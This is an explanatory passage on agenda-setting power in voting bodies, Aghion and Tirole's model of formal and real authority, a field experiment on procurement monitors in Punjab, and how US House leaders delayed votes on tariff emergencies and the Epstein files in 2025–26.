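She can do better with another fixed agenda that proposes *x* first and *y* second. Although a majority prefers *z* to *x*, everyone knows that *z* would lose to *y* in the second vote, while *x* would beat *y*. The first vote is in effect between *x* and *y*, so voters 1 and 2 pass *x*. But no agenda of this kind will get her *w*. Shepsle and Weingast showed that she cannot get any policy that the fallback *covers*. One policy covers another if it beats the other in a majority vote and every policy that beats it also beats the other. Here *z* covers *w*, because a majority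 prefers *z* to *w* and the only policy that beats *z* is *y*, which also beats *w*.

If there is a Condorcet winner, looking ahead protects voters even better. *No Way Out* (2025) describes it as a familiar result that this option wins whatever the agenda, under conditions that arise fairly naturally in politics. Members of the invented flying club would see that "many" leads to many equipped planes and "few" leads to a few basic ones. Two blocs prefer the second outcome, so they would vote for "few" in the first round, even though one of them would most like a large fleet.

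When majority preferences form a cycle, the protection that foresight gives voters against the proposer depends on which kinds of agenda the rules permit. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, the argument that foresight weakens the proposer covers only amendment agendas, in which each proposal is voted on against whichever one has survived so far. Congress and committees often use other kinds. A proposer who may use any kind that common parliamentary practice allows gains influence even over strategic voters.

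Suppose that, under an agenda like the flying club's, the voters first choose whether to consider only *w* and *x* or to consider *x*, *y* and *z*. If they choose the pair, *w* will win. If they choose the other group, they will vote first on *x* against *z*, then on the winner against *y*. These are the same two votes as in the fixed agenda that got the proposer *x*, so *x* will win again. Voters who look ahead see that their first choice is between *w* and *x*, and voters 1 and 3 choose *w*. All four policies were on the agenda and nobody voted foolishly, yet the proposer got the policy that, according to Shepsle and Weingast's result, she could not get.

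### A proposer who decides as she goes

Committee chairs and party leaders usually do not have to announce every proposal in advance, so they can see the result of one vote before choosing the next question. Ali and colleagues examine what happens when the proposer has this freedom but cannot commit herself to a later proposal. The freedom may not help her. In the fixed agenda that got her *x*, the prospect of *y* in the second vote made voters accept *x* in the first, but she might not want to carry out a plan like that when the time came.

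Suppose there are three votes. In the last one, she proposes her favorite of the policies that can beat the current fallback. If the fallback is *z*, only *y* can pass. If it is *y*, only *x* can pass, and if it is *x*, she can get *w*. Working backward gives the final outcome for every fallback and every number of votes remaining.

| Current fallback | One vote left | Two votes left | Three votes left |
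|---|---|---|---|
| *z* | *y* | *x* | *w* |
| *y* | *x* | *w* | *w* |
| *x* | *w* | *w* | *w* |
| *w* | *w* | *w* | *w* |

She begins by proposing *y* against *z*. The winner becomes the fallback for the two remaining votes, which will end in *w* if the fallback is *y* and in *x* if it is *z*. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *w* to *x*, so they pass *y*. She then proposes *x*. Passing it leads to *w* and rejecting it leads to *x*, so the same two voters pass it. In the last vote, they choose *w* over *x* directly.

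Voter 1 has therefore voted for *y*, his last choice, against *z*, his first. He did so because voters 2 and 3 would replace *z* with *y* if *z* were still there at the last vote. All three voters would be better off if they refused every proposal and kept *z*. But voter 1 knows that voters 2 and 3 would each gain by breaking that agreement at the end. He votes to protect himself against this, which gives the proposer what she wants.

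Short-sighted voters would pass the same three proposals in the same order, but with a different majority each time. Voters 2 and 3 would pass *y*, voters 1 and 2 would pass *x*, and voters 1 and 3 would pass *w*. With foresight, voters 1 and 3 form the majority every time. A record of who voted for each proposal, unlike a record of what passed, could therefore help to tell the two explanations apart.

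Ali and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the number of policies is finite, nobody is indifferent between any two of them, and the number of votes is at least one less than the number of policies. The proposer then gets her favourite from any starting fallback if and only if the choice is *manipulable*, meaning that for every policy except her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. Each extra vote lets her make one more move to such a policy, and because the number of policies is finite, these moves can end only at her favourite.

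If enough votes are held, she can also propose *w* at the start, instead of moving to it gradually, and win. The voters would accept *w* over *z*, although none of them prefers it, because they expect that rejecting it would lead to *w* anyway or to something a majority likes less.

### When the proposer cannot get her favourite

Manipulability can easily fail when there are only a few policies. Suppose majorities now prefer *x* to *w*, *x* to *z*, and *w* to *y*, with the other comparisons as before, so that *x* beats every other policy. If *z* survives to the last vote, the proposer will offer *x*, since that is the best she can get. Voters know this, so they refuse any earlier proposal that leads to *w*, and she gets *x* however many votes there are.

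In this case, a binding agenda would serve her better. She could propose *w*, her favourite, first and *y* second, and voters would pass *w* because rejecting it would leave them with *y*. Without a binding agenda, nobody believes that she would propose *y* in the second vote when she could get *x* instead, so she can't get *w* passed.

The same limit applies to a choice along a single dimension, such as the size of a school budget. In the Oregon example, the median voter wanted 100, the fallback was 40, and the board got 160 with one offer. If that budget then became the fallback, no majority would accept a larger one. More rounds of voting would not help the board if it already knew what voters wanted.

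A proposer can escape this limit by adding other issues. Ali and colleagues show that when policies are points in a space, the choice is almost always manipulable if the space has at least three dimensions, but not if it has one or two. She may therefore gain by attaching a matter that everyone considered settled, even if its fallback is already exactly what she wants, because the extra issue gives her more ways to find a change that some majority will accept.

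If the proposer can combine a policy with payments to particular voters or districts, the choice also becomes manipulable under any voting rule that gives no single voter a veto. Under simple majority rule, three votes are enough. In equilibrium she pays no one, because she could pay a different majority instead, which already makes refusal unattractive. An observer who looked for bribes or spending on favoured districts would find none, even though the possibility of such spending had decided the outcome.

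All of this assumes that the proposer knows every voter's ranking and that voters calculate correctly several steps ahead. The theorem shows that foresight is not guaranteed to protect voters, but not that actual chairs are dictators. Ali and colleagues cite Berry and Fowler, who found that the chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence on policy, and Fouirnaies, who found that interest groups give more campaign money to legislators with procedural authority. These findings suggest that the position is valuable, but they do not show that its holders usually get their first choice.

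### Why the last vote has to be final

In the table above, the proposer gets *y* with one vote, *x* with two and *w* with three. Daniel Diermeier and Pohan Fong (2011) and Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann (2014) studied the case where the number of votes is unlimited. Ali and colleagues report that in both studies the endless chance to reconsider severely limits the proposer's power.

The four policies show why. Suppose voting continues until nobody can pass another change, and delay does little harm to anyone. The voters expect *y* to last if they reach it, and they expect *x* to lead to *w*. When *y* is the fallback and the proposer offers *x*, voters 2 and 3 refuse because they prefer *y* to *w*. They can keep refusing as long as she keeps offering it, so *y* lasts, as the voters expected. Starting from *z*, the best she can get is *y*, which is no more than she would get with a single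 vote.

With a deadline, voters 2 and 3 cannot keep *y*. In the last vote, *x* can no longer lead to *w*, so voter 2 will join voter 1 in replacing *y* with *x*. Everyone expects this, which undermines the earlier refusals. Having a final vote therefore changes the outcome, even if a thousand votes come before it.

A proposer therefore does best with a moderate number of votes followed by a definite end. Ali and colleagues point out that if no natural deadline exists, she gains by inventing an excuse for one. Often a natural deadline does exist. A legislature setting next year's budget, for example, has to finish before the year begins and can consider only so many proposals before then.

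In the model, the chance to revisit a policy before a fixed date is just another round. It protects voters from a proposer only if they can expect further chances after that one. The people voting may still see such a chance as a protection. The tax cuts that Congress passed in 2001 and 2003 under President George W. Bush were due to expire in 2010, and Senator Dianne Feinstein said the expiry dates had been critical to her support because they would allow Congress to revisit the bill. Congress later extended the cuts to 2012.

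A proposer can keep her power even when bargaining is open-ended. Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, considers a proposer who keeps making offers until voters accept one. Each voter has some private information about a common factor that affects what they all want. If the voters' information is equally precise and everyone is very patient, the proposer can do as well as if she knew everything. If one voter is much better informed than the others, her success depends on how far the voters' preferences differ.

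The difference arises because voters in Diermeier and Fong's setting refuse a change when accepting it would open the way to another, whereas in Evdokimov's an accepted offer is final. He finds that a proposer can gain from not being bound to a single offer, and that requiring a larger majority can sometimes help her too. Oregon's school boards were in a somewhat similar position when they put a rejected budget back on the ballot, except that voters could not wait indefinitely because the schools might close.

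### Measuring the power of someone with no vote

Political scientists often measure power in a voting body by counting how often a member's vote makes the difference. The Banzhaf index takes every possible group of the other members, and asks how many of these groups lose without member *i* and win with him. In a body of *n* members,

Banzhaf index of *i* = (number of groups that *i* turns from losing to winning) / 2^(*n* − 1)

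If the members join a coalition one at a time, a member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which his arrival completes a majority. Each of the three voters in the example has a Banzhaf index of 1/2 and a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3. The proposer has no vote, so she never turns a losing group into a winning one, and both her indices are zero. Yet she gets her first choice, while the voters get their second, fourth and third choices.

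A defender of the indices could reply that no change passes without her, so every winning group should have to include her and at least two voters. Her Banzhaf index is then 1/2 and each voter's is 1/4, while her Shapley–Shubik index is 1/2 and each voter's is 1/6. These values are more sensible than zero and reflect her ability to refuse to schedule a vote. But they stay the same whether there is one vote, three votes or no last vote, although the outcome changes from *y* to *w* and back.

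*Propose or Vote* (2025) analyses a procedure in which each participant either proposes or votes. In a simple setting where everyone knows what the participants want, the procedure selects the Condorcet winner after a single round of voting. The proposer in Ali and colleagues' example is in a much stronger position because nobody else can make a proposal, not because she lacks a vote.

Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén suggested another approach in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (2004). They first work out what the outcome would be under the actual procedure, and then ask how much it would change if one participant wanted something slightly different. If *x*\* is the outcome and λ*ᵢ* is participant *i*'s favourite point, the measure for a given set of preferences is

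power of *i* = ∂*x*\* / ∂λ*ᵢ*

They average this over the participants' possible preferences to measure the power that comes with a position, whoever holds it.

The Oregon example shows how the measure behaves. If the board wants a budget of 140 and voters would accept up to 160, the board gets 140. If it wanted one dollar more, it would get one dollar more, so its power is 1. A small change in the median voter's favourite budget would make no difference, so his power is 0. If the board wants 200, it gets only 160, and wanting one dollar more would change nothing, so its power is 0. The most that voters will accept is twice the median voter's favourite minus the fallback. Raising his favourite by one dollar therefore raises the budget by two, so his power is 2. He has more influence at the margin than the board, but the budget is still 60 above what he wants.

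A rough version of the same test works for ranked policies. In the example with three votes, we swap two neighbouring policies in one participant's ranking, leave the other rankings alone, and see whether the outcome changes. Each participant has three possible swaps, and the outcome changes with all three of the proposer's and two of each voter's. The proposer's score is no longer zero, but it is not much higher than the voters', because her path from *z* to *w* depends on what each of them wants.

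A voter who changes the outcome by changing his ranking does not necessarily benefit. If voter 1 came to prefer *y* to *x*, a majority would no longer support moving from *y* to *x*. The proposer would be unable to move beyond *y*, and voter 1 would end up with his third choice when he could have had *w*, his second.

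## Purchasing offices in Punjab: approval without knowledge and approval delayed

The flying club's members could choose only among the options in front of them. A superior who is free to order something else may still rubber-stamp her subordinate's proposal because he knows more about it. In Aghion and Tirole's model of this situation, a superior who is short of time loses control to the person making the proposals. *The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) studied government purchasing in Punjab, Pakistan, where the advantage lay instead with some of the officials who approved purchases. These officials could hold a purchase for months, and the government paid more as a result.

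### A superior who can overrule but may not know

In the model, a superior (she) and a subordinate (he) can carry out at most one project. There are at least three possible projects, which at first look alike to both. Some would turn out very badly, so neither will pick one blindly. Doing nothing gives each a payoff of zero.

Each can investigate, and learns either what every project is worth or nothing. He learns what they are worth with probability *e*, and she does with probability *E*. Raising these probabilities takes effort, which lowers his payoff by *g*ₐ(*e*) and hers by *g*ₚ(*E*), and each further increase lowers it by more than the last.

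Her favourite project is worth *B* to her, and his is worth *b* to him. She gets α*B* on average if his favourite goes ahead, and he gets β*b* on average if hers does. The numbers α and β, which are above 0 and at most 1, measure how well their aims agree, or their *congruence*. In the simplest case, only two projects are worth considering, each person gains from just one of them, and α and β both equal the chance that they gain from the same one.

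If she has learned the projects' merits, she picks her favourite, whatever he recommends. If only he knows, he recommends his own favourite and she rubber-stamps it, since α*B* is better than nothing. If neither knows, nothing happens. The expected payoffs are therefore:

her payoff = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*ₚ(*E*)

his payoff = *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*ₐ(*e*)

In each line, the first term covers the cases where she knows, and the second covers those where only he does. Each person adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which gives two conditions:

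(1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*ₚ′(*E*)

(1 − *E*)*b* = *g*ₐ′(*e*)

The first condition means she investigates less when he is likely to bring her something acceptable. The second means he searches less when she is likely to know the answer herself, because his work affects the outcome only if she doesn't know it.

More checking makes people behave better when everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, as with tax evasion or embezzlement. But in Aghion and Tirole's model, nobody knows the right project in advance, and more checking makes the subordinate less willing to look for it. A purchasing office has both problems, since an officer may steal, or may be honest but not bother to find a cheaper supplier.

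A superior who knows nothing about the candidates can sometimes still protect herself from a loss. Suppose one of three serious candidates would lose her money, and her subordinate can prove which one it is. She can refuse to approve any proposal until he shows that it is not the losing one. But he can still choose whichever of the other two he prefers.

### When the superior gets busier

Suppose *B* and *b* are both 1, and α and β are both 0.5. His effort lowers his payoff by *e*²/2 and hers lowers her payoff by *cE*²/2, where *c* is higher the busier she is. The two conditions become 1 − 0.5*e* = *cE* and 1 − *E* = *e*. Solving them gives *E* = 1/(2*c* − 1).

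| Cost of her time, *c* | Chance she knows, *E* | Chance he knows, *e* | His proposal passes unchecked | Her payoff | His payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 44% | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1/7 | 6/7 | 73% | 0.47 | 0.44 |

When her time becomes twice as costly, she loses much of her control but is slightly better off. Her payoff would have fallen to 0.39 if he had kept searching at *e* = 2/3. But he is now less likely to waste his time, so he searches harder, and the extra proposals are worth more to her than the control she lost.

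She gains only because their aims agree fairly well. If α and β are 0.2, the same rise in *c* increases the share of unchecked proposals from 31 to 62 percent and lowers her payoff from 0.31 to 0.25. Aghion and Tirole therefore treat the effect of a busier superior as ambiguous in general.

She could also give him the formal right to choose. If congruence is 0.5, he would then search until he was certain to know, she would stop investigating, and she would get 0.5, more than in either row of the table. If congruence is 0.2, she would get only 0.2, so she does better to keep the right, whether *c* is 2 or 4.

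Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, doubt that a boss can give such a right away. She can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so on their view formal authority stays at the top, and she can delegate only informally, through an understanding that both sides find it worthwhile to keep. Aghion and Tirole allow for contracts, company charters and laws that give a subordinate an irrevocable right. They also describe superiors who keep the right but build a reputation for using it only in important matters. Such a superior may knowingly approve a proposal that is not the best one so that her subordinates keep making proposals, and her signature alone does not distinguish this from rubber-stamping.

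Being overworked can make this restraint more believable. A superior who promises to spend her afternoons playing golf may be tempted to come back and check, but one with too many subordinates doesn't have the time. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the firm always does best to give her so many that the last one would take up attention worth more than he brings in, if the others' behaviour stayed the same. The firm accepts this loss because the others search harder when she has less time for each of them.

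People may not respond as the model assumes, though. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, let laboratory participants keep authority or hand it over. Many kept it even when they would have earned more by giving it up. Those in control put in more effort than was best for them, and a large percentage of subordinates put in too little, even though more effort would have earned them more. If subordinates in real offices are equally unresponsive, a busy superior loses control and gets little extra searching in return. Herz and Zihlmann (2023) still called the empirical understanding of how decision hierarchies affect motivation "relatively poor".

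### What the subordinate keeps to himself

The subordinate often knows things that would make his superior's investigation easier, such as which projects are not worth looking at. If he tells her, she will investigate more. When she becomes informed, he gets β*b* from the project she prefers. When she does not, he gets *b* with probability *e*. A small improvement in her knowledge therefore helps him only if β is greater than *e*.

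In the example, β is 0.5 and *e* is at least 2/3, so he says nothing. In the table, his payoff rises from 0.39 to 0.44 when his superior's time becomes scarcer, so he likes her to be busy.

In this model, he would have no reason to hide anything if he held the formal right himself. She could not use the information to overrule him, and her suggestion would be useful when he had found nothing. Her power to overrule him is therefore one reason she lacks the knowledge to do it well. The result can reverse when their aims agree closely and passing on information takes effort. A subordinate may then make that effort, while someone who holds the formal right and is nearly sure to know the answer may not.

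Her menu is still complete, since she may order any project she likes. What she lacks is the information to tell the projects apart.

### Urgent decisions and late proposals

Aghion and Tirole also consider a superior who investigates only after she receives her subordinate's proposal, rather than at the same time as him. Suppose the proposal is for a new product that will sell until time *T*, when a better one replaces it. She earns nothing until she approves a project. If she learns the projects' merits, she launches her favourite and earns *B* a month from then on. If she stops investigating at time *S* and approves his proposal, she earns α*B* a month on average.

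Let *F*(*t*) be the chance that she has found the answer by time *t*, let *f*(*t*) be the rate at which that chance is rising, and let *r* be the rate at which she discounts later income. Her chance of finding the answer in the next month, if she has not found it yet, falls the longer she looks. She should stop when

α/(1 − α) = [*f*(*S*)/(1 − *F*(*S*))] × [1 − exp(−*r*(*T* − *S*))]/*r*

The left side compares what she loses by waiting with what she would gain by replacing his project with hers. The right side multiplies her chance of finding the answer soon by the discounted time left to benefit from it. If the right side is already smaller when the proposal arrives, she approves it without looking at it.

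Suppose α is 0.5, she does not discount, and *F*(*t*) is *t*/(1 + *t*), so she has an even chance of knowing after one month and an 80 percent chance after four. Under the rule, she should then give up after (*T* − 1)/2 months.

| Months left when the proposal arrives | Longest she will investigate | Proposals she approves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 months | 20% |
| 3 | 1 month | 50% |
| 1 | not at all | 100% |

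The less time the product has left, the less time she spends investigating and the more often she rubber-stamps. Trusting him more has a similar effect. If α were 0.8, she would stop investigating after one month, even with nine months left.

This gives a subordinate a reason to choose when his proposal arrives. Suppose he has nine months left and knows that his project is wrong for her. If he sends the proposal at once, it has a 20 percent chance of passing. If he holds it for six months, the chance is 50 percent, and if he holds it for eight, it is certain to pass.

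Waiting also means the project will run for less time. If he benefits only while it runs, the two effects cancel exactly on these numbers, and he can expect one month of benefit whether he sends it with nine months, three months or one month left. If he gains from the approval itself, for example because a supplier pays him a commission on signature, he does best to wait until the last month.

Aghion and Tirole mention late proposals but do not fully model them. They point out that a subordinate whose project suits the superior has no reason to wait, so the superior could take lateness as a warning and examine late proposals more closely. But she could learn little from lateness if good proposals also tended to arrive late, as they would in an office where everything is behind schedule.

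She can also avoid the problem by starting to investigate before the proposal comes. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and outside examiners of a thesis, who usually have to accept what they are given if they wait for the finished document. They may have the right to reject the annual report or the thesis, but by then they have no time to find out whether they should.

### Why counting refusals misleads

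Researchers studying who has effective control in a real organisation cannot observe *E* and *e*, but Aghion and Tirole suggest other evidence. Researchers can count how many people each superior supervises, how many superiors a subordinate answers to, and how many layers separate them. They can also send out questionnaires, find out whom other people in the organisation try to please, and check whom past decisions benefited, for example whether the chosen projects appeal more to the engineers who recommended them than to the managers who approved them.

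A subordinate who knows that his preferred option will be rejected may never propose it. Counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates seems a more direct measure, but the count could be low because subordinates have given up. Aghion and Tirole say that a researcher must correct for this self-censorship, which is difficult because the proposals nobody made are not in the files.

The count can mislead even if he always proposes his favourite. In the worked example, she overrules him when both know the projects' merits and they disagree, which happens with probability *Ee*(1 − α). This probability is about 6 percent when *c* is 4, and also when *c* is 1.08, because *E* is then 6/7 and *e* is 1/7.

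His proposals pass unchecked 73 percent of the time in the first office and 2 percent of the time in the second, where she makes nearly every decision on her own knowledge. She rarely overrules him in either office, because in the first she seldom knows enough to object and in the second he seldom has anything to propose. The rarity of overrulings therefore doesn't show which of them controls the decisions. Dahl and his critics had the same difficulty with the New Haven commission, which never vetoed the mayor's plans.

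Courts have also had to judge such matters when assigning liability. The usual reasoning is that a superior with the power to intervene should be liable for harm done by a subordinate who cannot pay for it. Aghion and Tirole report growing support among legal specialists for also considering effective control. On that view, a parent company with two subsidiaries would bear more responsibility for each one's actions than a parent with fifty, since it could more easily have known about them. Aghion and Tirole warn, however, that strict liability may lead companies to sell off activities they would otherwise run well, simply to avoid being liable for them.

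### Moving authority to the purchasing officers

Bandiera and colleagues worked with Punjab's provincial government on a field experiment that tested the effects of moving the formal right to decide. It covered 600 procurement officers, who buy goods for public bodies, in 26 districts. Monitors check the officers' purchases before they go through, a process that VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the research for policymakers, calls pre-audit monitoring. One treatment shifted authority from the monitors to the officers, and the other introduced financial incentives for the officers' performance.

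Autonomy alone reduced the prices officers paid by 9 percent without reducing the quality of what they bought, so the same budget could buy almost 10 percent more. The finding about quality is essential because an officer could easily pay less by buying worse goods.

Performance pay had a limited effect overall. Bandiera and colleagues attribute this to the monitors, some of whom tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year. If the main problem had been that officers had no reason to look for a good price, performance pay should have had a larger effect.

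| | Monitor tends to delay until the end of the year | Monitor does not |
|---|---|---|
| Officer gets more authority | larger effect on prices | smaller effect |
| Officer gets performance pay | little effect | prices fall |

Officers who received more authority spent more time on procurement, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts for a subordinate whose superior can no longer overrule him. But the extra time led to lower prices only where monitors caused delays. If more searching explained the whole gain, prices should have fallen under prompt monitors too. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from letting officers buy without waiting for a slow monitor. Suppliers may charge more when they expect a late order or late payment, and an officer who buys everything in the last weeks of the year has less time to compare offers.

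The model also helps explain why performance pay worked only under monitors who approved purchases promptly. A subordinate's return from more effort is (1 − *E*)*b*, where *b* is his stake and 1 − *E* is the chance that his work decides the outcome. Performance pay raises *b*, but this changes little if the monitor will hold a purchase until the end of the year whatever the officer does, because the officer's work then has little effect on the price. In Punjab the obstacle was delay rather than a better-informed superior, but delay would reduce the return on effort in the same way.

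### How far the evidence goes

The experiment changed the officers' authority and pay but not the monitors' habits. Districts with slow monitors may differ from the others in ways that also affect prices, such as having fewer suppliers. The 9 percent effect is therefore better established than the explanation based on delay.

Still, other explanations would have to account for why the two treatments worked in different places. Performance pay worked where the monitors were prompt. If the districts with slow monitors were just worse run and had more waste to remove, performance pay should have had its largest effect there.

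The price effects also do not show why monitors waited. A monitor might delay so that officers would try to please him, or perhaps pay him. Or he might have too many files, like the overloaded superior in the model, and reach most of them only near the end of the year. The public body would pay more in either case. The experiment shows that monitors affected what the government paid, but not that they got something they wanted in return.

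VoxDev concludes that governments should restrain their instinct to answer inefficiency and corruption with more monitoring, and that pre-audit is probably doing more harm than good in many places. Evidence from one province cannot establish that for other countries, where monitors may be quicker or officers less honest. Taking power from a bad monitor gives it to an officer who may be no better. Bandiera and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the problems at different levels of the hierarchy need to be balanced.

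Even in Punjab, the effects might change over time. VoxDev notes that greater autonomy could attract dishonest people to the officers' jobs. It could also improve supervision, because monitoring jobs with less power may attract better applicants. An experiment that changes the rules for officers already in their posts provides little evidence about who will apply for those posts later.

### Checking afterwards

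VoxDev recommends combining autonomy with a rigorous audit after the purchase. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate may act without approval, and the superior can later examine the results and reverse the action at some cost. She will then step in only when the loss from the action is greater than that cost.

For example, if pursuing an overpayment costs an auditor 600 rupees, he will ignore one of 200 rupees and pursue one of 2,000. Officers can make small decisions freely but still have reason to be careful with large ones. Their incentive to search is weaker than if nobody could reverse their decisions, but stronger than if they needed permission each time.

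Auditing a purchase afterward also removes the monitor's opportunity to delay it, because the goods have already arrived when he opens the file. Even if the audit takes a year, the office can use its printers in the meantime. An auditor may recover money from an officer who paid too much for a bridge, but the arrangement works less well for decisions that nobody can undo, such as where to build it.

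### Who bears the cost of waiting

The superior with an urgent product and the monitor in Punjab both have the formal right to approve. Time pressure weakens the superior's position because every month she spends investigating harms her own interests. The monitor can wait more comfortably, since delay mostly harms the office that needs the goods.

In the example with nine months left, a superior who bears the full loss from waiting gives up her investigation after four months. If she counted only a quarter of that loss, she would continue for seven months. If she counted none of it, she would never approve his proposal unchecked, and the nine months would run out unless she found the answer.

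While the monitor waits, the fallback applies and the office goes without what it ordered. An officer who receives a refusal can answer the reasons for it or complain to someone higher up. A delay gives him less to complain about, because the monitor has not decided anything. If he needs the goods soon, he may change the order to one he thinks the monitor will approve. The monitor has then influenced the purchase without refusing anything, and a list of approvals would not show this. The dates on which the monitor received and signed each file would be more informative.

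The effect of delay also depends on the rule for unanswered files. If a purchase lapses without approval by the end of the year, the monitor can block it by doing nothing, so the officer has to satisfy him before then. If it goes ahead unless someone objects, inaction helps the officer, and an overworked monitor will let most purchases through unread.

A government could therefore end the delays by treating every file as approved after one month. Whether it should depends on how the approver uses the time. In the example, the most she could get is nine months of *B*, if her favourite project started at once. If she investigates for up to seven months and approves as soon as she knows the answer, she gets the equivalent of 6.8 months of *B* on average. A one-month limit would cut that to 6.3, because half the proposals would go through unchecked.

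If she instead leaves the file in a drawer for seven months and then signs it, this yields the equivalent of one month, and the limit would raise it to four. The limit does little harm if she is investigating and a great deal of good if she is not, but an outsider who sees only a long wait and a signature cannot tell whether she investigated. Punjab provides some indirect evidence. When officers became less dependent on the monitors, prices fell but quality did not, which suggests that the government had been getting little in return for the wait.

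## The US House of Representatives, 2025–26: deciding when a majority may vote

The leaders of the majority party in the US House of Representatives can hold up a vote that other members would win, much as an official in Punjab could hold up a purchase by leaving it unsigned. The members have the formal right to decide, since a bill passes if more of them vote for it than against it. But the Speaker and the other leaders largely control which bills come to a vote, and when. In 2025 and 2026 they used that control to delay votes on the president's tariffs and on the government's files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Both votes eventually took place, and the leaders' opponents won.

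### How a bill gets to the floor

A new bill goes first to a committee, which may send it back to the House or never act on it. Most major bills then need a *special rule*, a resolution that sets how long members may debate the bill and which amendments they may offer. The Rules Committee writes it, and the Speaker in effect chooses most of that committee's members. The House votes on the special rule before it takes up the bill. One rule can cover several bills and can also change the House's own procedures.

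Members who want a vote that the leaders oppose can try a *discharge petition*. NPR's *A once rare legislative tool is causing headaches for Mike Johnson* (2026) traces it to 1910, when members were struggling against the powerful Speaker Joseph Cannon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2023), supporters usually write their own special rule for the bill. If the Rules Committee has not reported the rule after seven legislative days, they may file a petition to take it away from the committee.

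The petition needs 218 signatures, a majority of the 435 seats. According to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *House Practice*, the number stays at 218 even when seats are vacant. Members sign in public while the House is in session. They may withdraw their names until the 218th signature, which freezes the list. After seven more legislative days, a signer may announce that he will call for a vote, and the Speaker must schedule it within two legislative days of the announcement. A legislative day normally passes only when the House meets, so leaders can also slow a petition by keeping the House from meeting.

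Leaders can also respond with a rule of their own. In 2018, after a petition on an immigration bill reached 216 signatures, the Rules Committee offered its own terms for debating the bill. The House accepted them, and the bill failed.

A petition with 218 signatures can still fail if the leaders win back enough members before the vote. In March 2025 a petition to let new parents vote by proxy reached 218 within a day of being filed. The leaders added a provision to a special rule to block it, but the House rejected the rule by 222 to 206. A week later the House voted 213 to 211 for a new rule that set the parents' proposal aside. The new rule also revived "pairing", in which a member who is present offsets a colleague's absence by agreeing not to vote.

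### Tariff votes and days that did not count

President Trump used national emergencies as the basis for his tariffs on goods from Canada and several other countries. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, Congress can end an emergency by passing a joint resolution, and members can force a vote on one faster than with a discharge petition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), a committee has 15 calendar days to report the resolution. After that, any member may move to take it from the committee, and the motion needs only a simple majority. Calendar days pass whether or not the House meets, so House leaders could not slow this process by sending members home.

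The Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules, so the House could set aside the procedures in the Act. On March 11, 2025, it adopted a special rule under which each remaining day of that year's session "shall not constitute a calendar day" for resolutions ending an emergency declared on February 1. This kept the committee's 15-day period from running out. The table below lists the 2025 votes, as recorded in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *House Calendars, Final*.

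| Date | Vote | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 11, 2025 | 216–214 | Stops the clock for emergencies declared on February 1 |
| April 9, 2025 | 216–215 | Protects the April 2 emergency until September 30 |
| September 16, 2025 | 213–211 | Extends both to March 31, 2026, and adds the July 30 emergency |
| September 17, 2025 | 216–210 | Moves the end date forward to January 31, 2026 |
| February 10, 2026 | 214–217 | Fails; would have blocked votes until July 31 |

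Democratic majorities had used the same power. In 2019 they allowed a vote on ending Trump's emergency at the southern border, but suspended the Act's procedures for any later attempt to end it. In June 2021 they suspended the procedures for a Republican resolution to end the COVID-19 emergency. Two days later its sponsor introduced an identical one, and the House then blocked every resolution on that emergency.

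In 2025 a single Republican could have defeated any of the first three rules in the table by switching sides, because a tie defeats a measure. But the March rule also brought up a bill to fund the government, and the April rule brought up the budget. To oppose the calendar provision, a member who objected to nothing else had to vote against taking up her party's main business as well. The Oregon school boards had a similar advantage when they could put the whole budget into one question.

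In September, several Republicans threatened to vote no. James McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, told the House that they had given in after 45 minutes (Congressional Record, 2025). He mocked the concessions they had reportedly received, a working group on trade and an end date two months earlier.

The earlier date mattered because days began to count again in February 2026, and resolutions to end the Canada and Mexico emergencies were soon due for a vote. The leaders added another extension to a rule for three unrelated bills. Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026) describes how they delayed the vote on the rule while they pressed members to switch. The rule failed because Kevin Kiley, Thomas Massie and Don Bacon joined every Democrat in opposing it. Kiley objected to leaders using a rule to "smuggle in unrelated provisions".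 The Rules Committee met again that evening and reported a new rule without the tariff provision, so the defeat did little to set back the other bills.

The next day the House voted 219 to 211 to end the Canada emergency. Fortune (2026) reported that six Republicans voted for the resolution and one Democrat voted against it. The Council on Foreign Relations lists Dan Newhouse among the six. A day earlier, after the leaders worked to persuade him, Newhouse had voted for the rule that would have prevented this vote, so his support for the rule did not mean that he supported the tariffs.

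The leaders could keep the resolution off the floor only while almost every Republican supported them, and they postponed the vote by 11 months. Ending the emergency would have been much harder than getting a vote on the resolution, because the president could veto it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. With 430 House members voting, that was 287, and the resolution received 219. In 2019, both chambers voted to end the border emergency, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto by a vote of 248 to 181.

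Even without the delay, a veto would probably have preserved the tariffs. But the delay spared Republicans a public choice between the president and constituents who disliked the tariffs. It also kept the House from taking up a Senate-passed resolution against the Canada tariffs, according to The Washington Times (2026).

The House might not have had a majority for ending the emergency earlier. A member filed a discharge petition on the same resolution in May 2025, but it had not reached 218 signatures by the end of the year. Some members may have supported the tariffs then and changed their minds later, while others may have been willing to vote against the tariffs but not to sign the petition.

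### The Epstein files and one missing signature

Massie also led the petition, filed on September 2, 2025, for a vote on a bill requiring the Justice Department to release the Epstein files. The next day the House voted 212 to 208 to adopt a special rule that also approved a resolution directing a committee to continue its own investigation. The resolution gave Republicans a measure they could support without signing the petition.

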